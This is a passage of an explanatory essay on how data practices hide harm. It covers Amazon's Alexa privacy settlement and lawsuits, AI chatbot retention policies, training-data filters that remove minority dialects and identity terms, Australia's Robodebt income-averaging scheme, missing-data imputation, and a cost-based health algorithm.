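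The settlement's other terms may have mattered more than the fine. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, Amazon had to delete child profiles that nobody had used for 18 months, unless a parent asked to keep them. The FTC said the company also could no longer use voice or location data to create or improve any product after a customer had asked for it to be deleted. That restriction removes much of the benefit of keeping such data, whatever the size of the fine.

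In its public reply, Amazon said that it had discussed its approach to the children's privacy rules with the FTC before launching Alexa for children. Amazon required parental consent, and parents could view and delete recordings or choose not to save them. These controls are a reasonable answer to the complaint about the default, since parents could change it, but a weaker one to the allegations about deletion, because the government alleged that the controls had not done what parents thought they did. Amazon's statement did not address the history of the transcripts or the location data.

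### Alexa after the settlement

On March 28, 2025, Amazon removed a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which let some Echo speakers process commands themselves instead of sending the audio to Amazon's servers. According to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*, the company said its new generative AI features relied on the servers and that fewer than 0.03 percent of customers used the setting. That percentage is a poor measure of demand because the setting worked on only three Echo models, in the United States and in English.

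Amazon moved the remaining users to another setting, "Don't save recordings". Their audio now goes to the company's servers, but they can still refuse to have it saved. The Conversation (2025) reported that households that refuse lose Alexa's personalization features.

Users have also sued Amazon, and one case shows how hard it is to make a company pay for failing to delete data. In July 2025, a federal judge let registered Alexa users bring a class action under Washington State's consumer protection law (MLex, *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon*, 2025). The court dismissed the claim in March 2026 (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Judge Robert Lasnik assumed for the purposes of the motion that Amazon had broken its promise to delete audio and had misled users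 about transcripts. But none of the plaintiffs claimed to have tried to delete a recording, so he found no evidence that these practices had injured them.

Other plaintiffs might do better, but they would have to find out that a deletion had failed, and the government stressed in its complaint that consumers cannot check. According to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*, the users asked the court in April 2026 to restore their claim, and Amazon opposed the request in May.

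Judge Lasnik let three people who lived with an Echo, but had not registered it themselves, continue with claims under wiretapping laws. Their claims concern false wakes, in which the speaker mistakes some other sound for the wake word and records a conversation nobody meant it to hear. His order includes figures that make the same fault look either negligible or fairly common. An Echo decides about 2.4 million times a month whether it has heard the wake word, and it wrongly wakes about once in a million decisions:

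2,400,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 2.4 false wakes a month.

However, false wakes account for about one in a hundred recordings. Amazon internally described them as "exceedingly rare" but declined to call them "very rare" in public, because most people would eventually experience one. Some of its staff evidently understood that the impressive figure would mislead customers.

Amazon could owe much more in an Illinois case. Illinois law requires a company to give written notice and obtain consent before collecting a voiceprint, and to disclose how long it will keep the voiceprint. Levine (2025) reported in *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* that a federal court had certified a class of Illinois residents whose voiceprints Amazon created for Alexa. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2025) put the class at 1.2 million people. The law sets damages of at least 1,000 dollars for each negligent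 violation, so one violation per person would cost at least 1.2 billion dollars, 48 times the 2023 penalty. Amazon denies the allegations. A first mediation in February 2026 produced no settlement, and the parties scheduled a second for October 29.

### How long AI companies keep chats

The makers of AI chatbots have similar reasons to keep what users tell them. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined 28 policy documents and related pages from six American companies. All six appeared to train their models on consumers' chats by default, but their retention periods varied much more. The table gives the policies as of May 2025, except for Anthropic's, which changed that autumn.

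| Company | How long it keeps consumer chats |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Indefinitely |
| Anthropic | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days |
| Google | 18 months by default, which users can change to three or 36; three years for chats that human reviewers have seen |
| Meta | Indefinitely, for as long as it needs them for its products, legal duties or interests |
| Microsoft | For a limited time |
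| OpenAI | Indefinitely |

The limits have exceptions. King and colleagues found that every company appeared to keep some chats indefinitely, mostly to investigate safety problems or assess quality.

Anthropic's policy explicitly links training to retention. Until September 2025, the company trained only on the chats of consumers who had opted in. Anthropic (2025) then asked existing users to choose in a pop-up window, by October 8, whether to allow training. It keeps new chats about 60 times as long for users who allow training as for those who refuse. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, a log that runs to July 2026, lists no later change to the five-year retention period. Users can at least see this trade-off before they choose, which Alexa users could not do with the transcripts.

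Microsoft excludes signed-in users under 18 from training, and Google trains on teenagers' chats only if they opt in. Meta and OpenAI accept users from the age of 13 and mention no special treatment for minors, so King and colleagues think both probably train on minors' chats by default.

Long retention gives more people a chance to see what a user wrote. King and colleagues cite journalists who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw identifying details, and the journalists identified at least one user from the chats they received. Microsoft says it removes names, addresses and other identifiers before training, but a long conversation about someone's illness or family can still identify that person.

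A model trained on a chat may also retain information from it after the chat is deleted. The developer can then keep benefiting from the chat, much as Amazon allegedly did from the transcripts, unless a regulator orders it to delete the model too. The FTC has ordered three other companies to do so.

Business customers usually get better privacy terms. OpenAI does not train on an organization's data unless the organization opts in, and Anthropic's five-year retention period applies only to consumer accounts. A business can have lawyers read the contract and take a large account elsewhere, so a developer that ignored its wishes would lose money. Exposure may harm someone asking a chatbot about an HIV diagnosis more than a company sharing its sales figures, but that person has far less power to negotiate how long the developer keeps the conversation.

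## Training-data filters that remove text by and about minorities

Amazon kept data that users had asked it to delete, but companies can also do harm by deleting too much. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge collection of mostly web text. Its developers discard much of that text before training because the web is full of spam, pornography and abuse. Their filters can remove some groups' writing far more often than other people's, while the totals that a data team watches barely change.

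### How filters choose text

The simplest filter removes every page that contains a word on a list. If the list includes "sex", the filter removes a page of medical advice that uses the word as well as a pornographic page.

A toxicity classifier is a small machine-learning model trained on thousands of online comments that people have rated as toxic or harmless. It learns which wording goes with which rating, then gives any new text a score between 0 and 1. An engineer sets a threshold, and the program removes any text that scores above it. Comments that insult gay people often contain the word "gay", so a classifier trained on them may also give a high score to a wedding announcement that contains the word.

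A quality classifier compares web pages with text that the developers consider good. For GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. In *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues tested ten quality and language filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. Set to discard the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, a replica of GPT-3's filter removed a third of those by home inspectors. The quality classifiers also removed pages by people in less prestigious jobs slightly more often. Contrary to what Lucy and colleagues had expected, the filters favored individuals' pages over the polished pages of organizations, and a country's wealth made no significant difference.

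Some developers now use an existing language model to rate pages against a written definition of quality, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), but someone still has to write that definition.

### The C4 word list

Google researchers built C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from an April 2019 copy of the web and used it to train a model called T5. One of their filters used a list of "bad" words originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. A search engine loses little by not suggesting a word, but the researchers used the list to discard whole pages.

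Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with and without the list. The list removed 30 million of 395 million pages (7.6 percent), which contained 21 percent of the words. The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the others, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, about 31 percent fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups were about medicine, science, law or politics.

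Dodge and colleagues then estimated which variety of English each page used. The list had removed 42 percent of the pages in African American English and 32 percent of those in the English associated with Hispanic Americans, compared with 6.2 percent of those in the English associated with white Americans and 7.2 percent of the rest.

These rates depend on a program trained on tweets and census data to recognize dialects. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English with training in linguistics to check pages that the program had labeled as that dialect. Even in the best-performing range of the program's scores, the speakers found features of the dialect in only 45 percent of the pages. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The true removal rate for pages by African Americans could therefore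 be higher or lower than 42 percent.

Rates like these can shrink a small group's share of the data considerably. Suppose a group writes 1 percent of all pages, and a filter removes 42 percent of its pages but only 6 percent of everyone else's. Out of every 100 pages, 0.58 of the group's pages remain, along with 99 × 0.94 = 93.06 of the others. The group's new share is

0.58 / (0.58 + 93.06) ≈ 0.62 percent.

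The group has lost more than a third of its share, while the filter has kept 93.64 percent of all pages. If it had treated the group like everyone else, it would have kept 94 percent. An engineer who sees only the total would have to notice a difference of 0.36 percentage points, which would be even smaller for a smaller group, and guess the reason.

By Deas and colleagues' count, African American English made up 0.11 percent of pages in C4 before the word-list filter and 0.07 percent after it. The filter made the shortage worse, but most of the shortage came from earlier steps, including the decision to rely on web pages.

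### Filters that weigh the whole text

Classifiers can also remove minority text disproportionately, though they might do better than word lists because they can take context into account. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality on equal numbers of web pages in African American English and white mainstream English. Thirteen of the 16 were more likely to remove the pages in African American English.

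Length may explain some of this difference. The African American pages were about a third shorter on average, and Lucy and colleagues had found that nearly all the classifiers they tested scored longer pages higher. Deas and colleagues also compared average scores, which do not show how many pages a developer would lose at a given threshold.

In a second test, Deas and colleagues gave the same filters tweets, hip-hop lyrics and transcripts of conversations, all in African American English. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the transcripts than the tweets or lyrics. Everyday conversation represents the dialect best, but few transcripts are available online, so the researchers think the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

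Filters also keep some text that is not worth having. The three native speakers agreed that some C4 pages contained features of the dialect, but judged that 51 percent of those pages were probably not written by a native speaker. Some came from companies using the style in advertising. A developer who added pages like these to raise the dialect's share of the data could teach a model a caricature. The speakers also showed little or no agreement on which texts were appropriate for a model to imitate or which reinforced stereotypes, so consulting members of a group will not always settle what a filter should remove.

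### Mentions of women and men

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested seven filters on samples of web text. They searched the samples for the names of people listed in Wikidata, a database that records their gender and origin, and counted how many mentions each filter removed. The table combines their figures for people of Western and "post-colonial" origin for four of the filters.

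| Filter | Mentions of men removed | Mentions of women removed | Women's share of remaining mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 21.5% |
| C4's word list | 2.2% | 4.0% | 21.2% |
| Toxicity classifier from the Dolma corpus | 0.3% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.4% | 12.4% | 22.1% |
| Quality classifier based on pages linked from Reddit | 44.3% | 33.2% | 24.7% |

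The filters meant to remove harmful text removed a larger share of women's text than of men's. The quality filters did the opposite and removed far more text overall, so a developer who used the word list and the Reddit-based classifier together would probably end up with a higher proportion of women's text than the raw web has.

Stranisci and Hardmeier discount the result for men because the quality filters kept most of the sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful. This shows that the quality filters are bad at removing abuse, but the removed mentions of men matter just as much to anyone who wants to know who is left in the data. Some of the difference for women was intended. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor.

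### The 2026 audit

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) examined four training-data filters and three guardrails, which are models that check users' messages and a finished chatbot's answers. C4's word list flagged 76.8 percent of sentences that mentioned transgender people, against 48.5 percent of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. It flagged 61.4 percent of sentences that mentioned women and 47.3 percent of those that mentioned men. All three guardrails showed differences in the same direction.

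Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages only for sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so the figures do not mean that the list removes three quarters of all sentences about transgender people. In the earlier test by Stranisci and Hardmeier, where no filter had preselected the text, the same list removed 2 to 4 percent of mentions. It also removed more mentions of women than of men in that test, which makes that part of the newer result more believable.

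The most extreme figure is for Central America, where the word list flagged 99.3 percent of the sentences in the pool that mentioned people from the region. Two of the guardrails flagged more than 95 percent, while one of the toxicity classifiers flagged 8.1 percent and the other 0.4 percent. A single listed word may be responsible for the word list's figure, perhaps on a few pages that repeat it many times, but Stranisci and colleagues do not report which words matched. Someone should check, because one bad entry could be deleted from the list. A single word would not fully explain the guardrails' results, though, since they assess whole sentences. The sentences they flagged may have come from pages that really were pornographic.

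Stranisci and colleagues also had people judge 500 of the sentences. The annotators would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged and 91.3 percent of what the guardrails flagged. One filter flagged a sentence about how to examine a wart, but an annotator wanted to keep it because people with warts might need it.

The annotators were two linguistics students on an internship, who agreed on 85 percent of their judgments. Two people cannot represent everyone the filters affect. The sample also deliberately contained many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, and these are likely to be borderline. The 88.5 percent is therefore good evidence that filters often flag text a reader would keep, but not a reliable estimate of how often this happens across the web.

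### Text by a group and text about it

The audits measure the loss of text by minorities and of text about them. Dialect is a rough sign of who wrote a text, while names and identity words show whom it is about. Most filters will keep a newspaper profile of a Black senator in mainstream English, but they may remove a Black teenager's post about a football game if it is in African American English. If filters removed only such posts, a model trained on the remaining text could produce plenty of accurate information about African Americans and still misinterpret questions from many of them.

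The C4 list removed text by minorities, including pages in African American English, and text about them, including many pages that mentioned sexual orientation. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of the removed pages and found that 22 percent of those containing "lesbian" and 36 percent of those containing "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Some were about same-sex marriage. Most of the pages containing these words were ones the list's makers meant to remove, but the rest included much of what a model would need to discuss gay people's ordinary lives.

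Lucy and colleagues point out that some people would rather keep their writing out of a model, so a filter that removes it does not always harm them. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more text from African Americans without their consent could expose private information. A data team that wants to correct an imbalance should therefore be careful about where it gets the extra text.

### From filtered text to a worse model

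Dodge and colleagues predicted that models would perform poorly on text from and about the groups whose pages the list removed, but they did not train a model to test this. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar experiment at DeepMind, in which the researchers trained one model on C4 and three others on versions from which a toxicity classifier had removed more pages. The mildest filter kept 85 percent of the pages and the strictest kept 22 percent.

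They compared the models' loss, or prediction error, on different groups' text. Filtering raised the loss for every group, but more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. The unfiltered model had already done worse on the African American English tweets, with a loss of 5.53 against 4.77, so filtering widened an existing gap. Filtering also created new gaps. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, but the filtered models did worse on the sentences about women. Among the ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict, but their loss increased the most after filtering.

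This is good evidence that filtering can cause the harm, because the models differed only in their training data. But they were all trained on text from C4, which the word list had already filtered, so the experiment measures the effect of a second filter. The models were also very small by current standards, at 1.4 billion parameters, and had no further training to follow instructions. Welbl and colleagues warn that a small average difference in loss may also hide very bad results on particular topics.

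The filtering did reduce toxic output. In 25 attempts per harmless prompt, the unfiltered model produced at least one toxic continuation for 44 percent of prompts, compared with 17 percent for the most strictly filtered model. Human raters also found that model's continuations of African American tweets less toxic. Filtering may both help and harm the same people, because the model produces fewer insults against them but also handles text by and about them less well.

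Developers can also reduce toxicity after training, but this doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports that detoxification methods made models worse at continuing African American English, and attributes this to biased examples of toxic text. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that adding text from the forum 4chan to the training data made untreated models more toxic, but made models less toxic when researchers steered them away from toxic language. If this holds for larger models, developers could filter less before training. However, the experiment was about toxicity and does not show that minorities would get a better model.

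### What a data team sees

A team building a training set tracks how much text it has kept and how well models trained on that text score on standard tests, called benchmarks. Neither figure usually provides information about particular groups.

A filter that removes text by and about minorities may even raise benchmark scores, and a team that looked only at those scores would count it as an improvement. Deas and colleagues note that common benchmarks draw on academic exams and video captions, which are unlikely to contain African American English. A filter can therefore remove the dialect completely without lowering such a score. *FineVision* (2025), a study of data for models that handle images and text, cites an experiment in which keeping only images with English captions made a model worse for underrepresented socioeconomic groups but better on benchmarks centered on Western countries.

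Teams could break these figures down by group. Welbl and colleagues calculated loss by dialect, and the makers of Dolma, an open training corpus, tested their toxicity classifier on different dialects of English. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets and found that recent ones tend to include little about filtering, with Dolma a notable exception. Google covered it in a short paragraph of its report on the Gemma models, and they found no mention of filtering for harmful text in the reports on DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral. Some of these companies may privately check for differences between groups, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do.

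C4's makers probably did not know how their list affected dialects. To an engineer, a list of obscene words looks like a tool against pornography, so their ignorance may also have been an interpretive deficit. But Dodge and colleagues published their audit in 2021, together with a version of C4 made without the list, and four years later Stranisci and Hardmeier still found few attempts to deal with the problem. For developers who had read the audit, weak incentives are a better explanation than ignorance, because a team gets no credit on the usual benchmarks for keeping a dialect.

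The version without the list is 75 gigabytes larger. At the storage team's monthly charge of 2 cents per gigabyte, storing the extra text would cost $1.50 a month, so storage costs do not explain the list's use either. The harder part is finding a better way to remove the pornography and abuse that come with the extra text.

### The cost of balanced training data

When the missing text was never on the web, a developer has to pay someone to produce it. Chaintreau, Maio and Ziani (2025), in *The Cost of Balanced Training-Data Production in an Online Data Market*, built a mathematical model of what this would do to a market. Sellers produce examples for several groups, a marketplace uses them to make predictions, and buyers pay according to how accurate the predictions are for each group. With n examples from a group, accuracy is

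Z − α / n^β,

where Z is the highest possible accuracy, α sets how far below it a small dataset falls, and β determines how quickly more examples close the gap. If accuracy for a group is worth ρ to the market and each example costs κ to produce, sellers who serve the group produce an amount proportional to

(ρ / κ)^(1/(1+β)).

Suppose β is 0.5, and examples of a rare language cost twice as much as those of a common one but are worth a quarter as much. The ratio ρ/κ is then one-eighth as large for the rare language, and sellers produce (1/8)^(1/1.5) = 1/4 as much of it.

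This market has prices, which the data team lacks, and they accurately reflect what buyers will pay. The imbalance arises because buyers will pay less for accuracy on some groups. A price for training data would therefore not protect a group whose members have little money to spend, even if everyone in the market responded to it perfectly.

Chaintreau and colleagues then let the marketplace reject any dataset that lacks fixed proportions of each group. In a small market, if one group's examples are expensive and buyers will pay little for them, sellers may stop producing data for anyone, which can leave even an underrepresented group with less than before. Any set of proportions can cause this in some market. But if sellers already produce some data for every group, requiring equal shares never stops the market from forming, whereas requiring any other proportions might.

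As more buyers join the market and the value of at least one group's data keeps rising, the share of profits that sellers and the marketplace lose because of the rule approaches zero, though the loss in dollars may not disappear.

Chaintreau and colleagues proved this result for a simplified market and did not test it on real prices. They assume that examples from one group teach a model nothing about another, which probably overstates the cost of balance, since English dialects share most of their grammar and vocabulary. Their rule also requires every seller to supply examples from every group. A marketplace could probably achieve the same balance for less by letting some sellers specialize in rare dialects and checking only the combined dataset.

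## Australia's Robodebt scheme and the default that filled in missing earnings

When data is missing, a fallback rule often supplies a figure that nobody has checked. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used such a rule to calculate welfare debts, in a scheme known as Robodebt. The scheme was automated but did not use machine learning. Its central calculation was a division that anyone could do by hand, so its errors did not come from an opaque model.

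### How averaging created debts

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what the recipient earns each fortnight. The scheme relied on tax records that showed only the total each employer had reported paying a person in a financial year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared these totals with the earnings recipients had reported and told recipients to explain any discrepancy online.

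If someone did not reply, or did not explain the discrepancy, the program divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights and recalculated the benefit. The department then demanded repayment of the difference, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

Suppose someone earns 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 on a benefit of 600 dollars. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 200 in a fortnight. This person earns nothing while on the benefit, so the full 600 dollars is correct. But the tax record shows only a total of 26,000 dollars for the year, and averaging turns it into

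26,000 / 26 = 1,000 dollars a fortnight.

At that income the benefit would be

600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = 200 dollars.

The program therefore counts 400 dollars of each payment as an overpayment, which adds up to a debt of 5,200 dollars over 13 fortnights. The person actually owes nothing, but the department could add a 10 percent penalty.

The program often used the employment dates the employer supplied. With the right dates, it would have spread the 26,000 dollars over the 13 fortnights worked and found no debt. If the employer had reported the whole year instead, the program would have spread the money over all 26 fortnights and found a false debt.

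Averaging is harmless for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But Peter Whiteford, who analyzed the scheme for the official inquiry, pointed out in The Conversation (*Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*) that many benefit recipients do not work standard full-time hours, and that the academic year does not match the tax year. He had warned about averaging in 2017, and told the ANU Reporter that he thought at the time "they can't possibly have done that".

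Human Services had used averaging before, but rarely, and usually when the recipient agreed that it reflected their real income. Staff could also ask employers for details. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the missing details themselves, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. The department started with 866,857 possible overpayments. According to Information Age, it aimed to raise as many debts in a week as it had usually raised in a year.

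### What the scheme was supposed to save

The government included Robodebt in its May 2015 budget, in a package that it expected to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years. Most of the savings were to come from Robodebt. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion dollars from about 433,000 people, or roughly 4,100 dollars each. It recovered about 751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people did owe money, and some owed at least as much as they had paid. But averaging alone gave the government no legal basis for demanding repayment.

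The scheme also failed financially. Minister Shorten quoted the inquiry's estimate that the scheme cost 971 million dollars to run and wind back (Department of Social Services, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*). The net cost was 565 million, which implies savings of only about 406 million.

While the scheme was running, however, a false debt looked like a success, because the invented 5,200 dollars in the example would count toward the savings target just as a real overpayment would. Human Services also announced that about 80 percent of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20 percent an error rate. Neither figure measured how many of the debts were wrong, since the false debt in the example would be counted in the 80 percent.

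### Warnings and what became of them

Catherine Holmes led the official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which made 57 recommendations. Readers can follow the warnings through two departments in a summary of the findings released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

The compliance staff at Human Services who proposed the scheme in June 2014 thought the law allowed it. They had misread a provision that permits averaging only in specific circumstances, and they believed the department had always calculated debts this way. The experts on benefits law worked at another department, Social Services. At this stage the case fits Gogoll's account fairly well, since the people who knew how the system would work were in a different department from those who knew why that was a problem.

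Lawyers at Social Services advised in late 2014 that debts calculated by averaging might not be lawful. The law journal LSJ reports that the Commission found no evidence that this advice reached Human Services at the time. But in January 2015 Social Services sent its objections to Human Services, and a manager there passed them to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD".

In February the minister for social services, Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister, signed a briefing that said the plan would need new legislation. Within two weeks, Human Services had drafted a proposal for Cabinet that said no legislation was needed. Cabinet approved the proposal, which did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the department assessed income would not change.

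Morrison told the Commission that officials had described averaging to him as an established practice. The Commission rejected this as untrue and found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently changed. Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, said her failure to correct the proposal was an oversight. The Commission concluded that she knew it was misleading and stayed silent because Morrison wanted the scheme and the savings depended on averaging.

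The table lists some of the other warnings.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Human Services found that just over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from manual calculations | It went on developing the scheme |
| Mid-2015 | About 60 percent of the 2,600 people in a pilot did not respond | A manager stopped the written briefing before it reached Campbell |
| January 2017 | An acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging | Campbell told staff to stop work on the request |
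| February 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked for Social Services' legal advice | Social Services withheld the 2014 advice, then sent it within a week with a false explanation |
| March 2017 | A tribunal ruled that averaging was unlawful | Human Services did not appeal, and kept the scheme |
| June 2017 | The consultancy PwC had nearly finished a critical report | Campbell decided that it should not be delivered |

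In the 95 percent figure, a difference of a few dollars would count as much as one of thousands, but the figure was still a good reason to check the size of the errors before sending hundreds of thousands of letters. The pilot result was probably more alarming. Officials defended averaging as a last resort for people who did not supply their own figures, but if 60 percent of people didn't respond, averaging would be used for most people.

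These signals existed but were suppressed, and most were easy to understand. The lawyers had put their concern in a sentence that any minister could understand, but the drafters of the Cabinet proposal left it out. By July 2017 the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families had named the scheme as a factor, but he did not order a comprehensive review.

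Figures on completed reviews and savings passed easily up the hierarchy. Throughout 2016, Human Services used them to tell its minister that the scheme was a resounding success, and its briefings omitted staff concerns. A compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, raised problems with her managers in early 2016 and emailed Campbell directly in January 2017. Her warnings may have carried less weight because she was junior, which would be a case of credibility attenuation, but more senior people with stronger evidence had no more success.

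Ignorance, misunderstanding and weak incentives each affected different people. Most of the Cabinet did not know that the scheme relied on averaging, and the staff who first proposed it did not recognize the legal problem. Several senior officials knew enough to stop it or at least ask questions, but the Commission repeatedly attributed their silence to what their superiors wanted to hear. For example, it found that the chief lawyer at Human Services did not recommend independent legal advice because she knew that executives did not want it. Much of the ignorance among superiors therefore resulted from their subordinates' incentives to stay silent.

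Several of the Commission's recommendations would make warnings harder to remove. Departments would have to attach to each budget proposal any legal advice on the need for legislation, and document the assumptions behind promised savings. The Commission also suggested that the government publish the rules that automated decision systems follow and consider setting up a body to audit their decisions.

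### The settlements

Victims brought a class action in November 2019, the month the scheme ended. The government settled a year later, on the day the trial was due to start, and a court approved the settlement in June 2021. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, it was $112 million in interest, including legal costs. The refunds of about $750 million were separate.

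The Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. These supported a more serious claim, that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In September 2024, two victims sought to appeal against the first settlement. A year later the government agreed to pay up to 475 million dollars in additional compensation, which Attorney-General Rowland announced in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*. Legal and administrative costs could bring the total to as much as 548.5 million.

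Justice Beach approved the agreement in June 2026. People who had repaid money toward an unlawful debt can choose a fixed payment of 1,750 dollars in most cases, or submit evidence of their losses to seek more. He expected the last individual claims to be paid by the end of July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

How much the harm cost the government depended on what it had disclosed. The first settlement came before the most damaging documents were disclosed, and once they were, compensation rose from A$112 million to as much as A$587 million. By then Morrison and Campbell had long since left the posts in which they could have stopped the scheme.

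### Missing values in machine learning

Data scientists face the same gap whenever a record is incomplete. Filling it with an average, which they call imputation, is a standard step in preparing data. The main alternative is to drop the record. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel, 2025) cites a 2012 survey in which 81 percent of studies dropped incomplete records.

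Both methods are safest when values go missing purely by chance, but often they don't. People from one group may leave a question blank more often than others, or people may leave it blank because of what their answer would be, as when those with little education prefer not to say so. In the second case, a program has few similar people to learn from. *A Total Statistical Error Framework for Comparing Census Data Collection Methods* (2026) describes a test in which researchers deleted 1,500 of 30,000 census records based on income, mostly those of people with high incomes. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, recovered the correct income for only 17 percent of the deleted records.

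Bhatti and colleagues tested how the method of handling missing data affects differences between groups in a model's results. They removed values at a rate of 50 percent from three datasets that researchers often use to study fairness, on credit risk, income and rearrest. They then either dropped the incomplete records or filled the gaps with the most common value, a prediction from the other columns, or values from the most similar people. They trained four kinds of model on the results and measured differences between groups, such as the difference between men and women in how often the model wrongly predicted a good outcome.

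The method of handling missing data made a statistically significant difference in 13 of the 18 comparisons. Dropping records gave the smallest gaps on average, while filling in the most common value or copying values from similar people gave the largest. A plausible reason is that these two methods distort the facts that best predict the outcome, so the model relies more on other facts that are related to sex or race. The gaps also depended on the type of model and were smallest for random forests. Improving fairness reduced accuracy only in the credit data.

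An older paper, *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019), favored imputation as a better compromise between fairness and performance, and called ignoring missing values "a rather ugly practice for fairness". The two papers disagree less than it seems, because the 2019 paper judged methods by which gives a developer the best range of models to choose from, while Bhatti and colleagues judged them by which produces the smallest gaps. Bhatti and colleagues' test was also somewhat artificial. Half is a lot of missing data, and before they started they removed 3,620 people from the income data because their records really were incomplete, although those people are the most relevant to a study of missing data.

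They also tested every model on complete records. *Fairness and Missing Values* points out that a developer can drop an incomplete record from the training data, but a deployed system still has to do something when a real person's record has a gap. Human Services could not have solved its problem by deleting everyone with missing fortnightly earnings from a dataset, but it could have asked the employer for the missing figures or left the person alone. A fallback rule can send a case to a human being instead of inventing a number, but that costs money, and Robodebt was in large part meant to avoid that cost.

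Filled-in values can also distort a team's measure of unfairness. A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it may use a model to guess. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that the measured gap between groups then depends partly on each group's rejection rate multiplied by the model's average error for the people rejected. The table gives an invented example.

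| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would really repay | 70% | 55% |
| Rejected | 20% | 60% |
| Overestimate of repayment among those rejected | 5 points | 20 points |
| Error added to the group's average | 1 point | 12 points |
| Measured repayment rate | 71% | 67% |

The real gap is 15 points, but the lender measures 4. A team with a target for reducing the measured gap could meet it by rejecting more of group B, as long as the model kept overestimating how many of them would have repaid. Robodebt's savings were similarly misleading because the department counted the output of its own guess as evidence that the guess was right.

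Dropping incomplete records, rather than filling in the gaps, can leave an auditor with too little evidence. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) is about software that helps decide whether a health insurer should approve a treatment in advance. When the evaluators excluded patients with unknown demographic details, the results for sex, age and socioeconomic status hardly changed, but the estimates for race became less certain because too few records remained. A company in this position may truthfully report that it found no significant racial difference, even though it had too few records to detect a moderate one.

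## Discrimination hidden by tracked figures in health care and policing

Every false debt that Robodebt created counted toward its savings target, so the figure that managers watched improved as the harm grew. A figure can mislead in this way even when it is much closer to an organization's goal. American hospitals have used patients' costs to judge patients' need for care, and British police have counted possible suspects to judge how well a face-search system works, and both figures hid discrimination.

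### Spending as a measure of need

Many American health systems run programs that give extra help, such as a dedicated nurse, to patients with several serious illnesses. Places are limited, so the systems use algorithms to score patients and pick out those who seem to need help most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm of this kind that affected millions of people.

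They compared its scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put patients forward for its program if their scores were in the top 3 percent. At that cutoff, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic conditions than white patients, with an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8.

The algorithm did not use race. It was built to predict each patient's future medical costs, and it did so about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they had less access to care.

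Suppose two patients have the same five illnesses. One sees specialists regularly and will cost 9,000 dollars next year. The other has no clinic nearby and will cost 7,200 dollars. If the program takes everyone with a predicted cost above 8,000 dollars, an algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will select only the first patient. Improving the algorithm's accuracy would not help the second patient, because the prediction is already correct.

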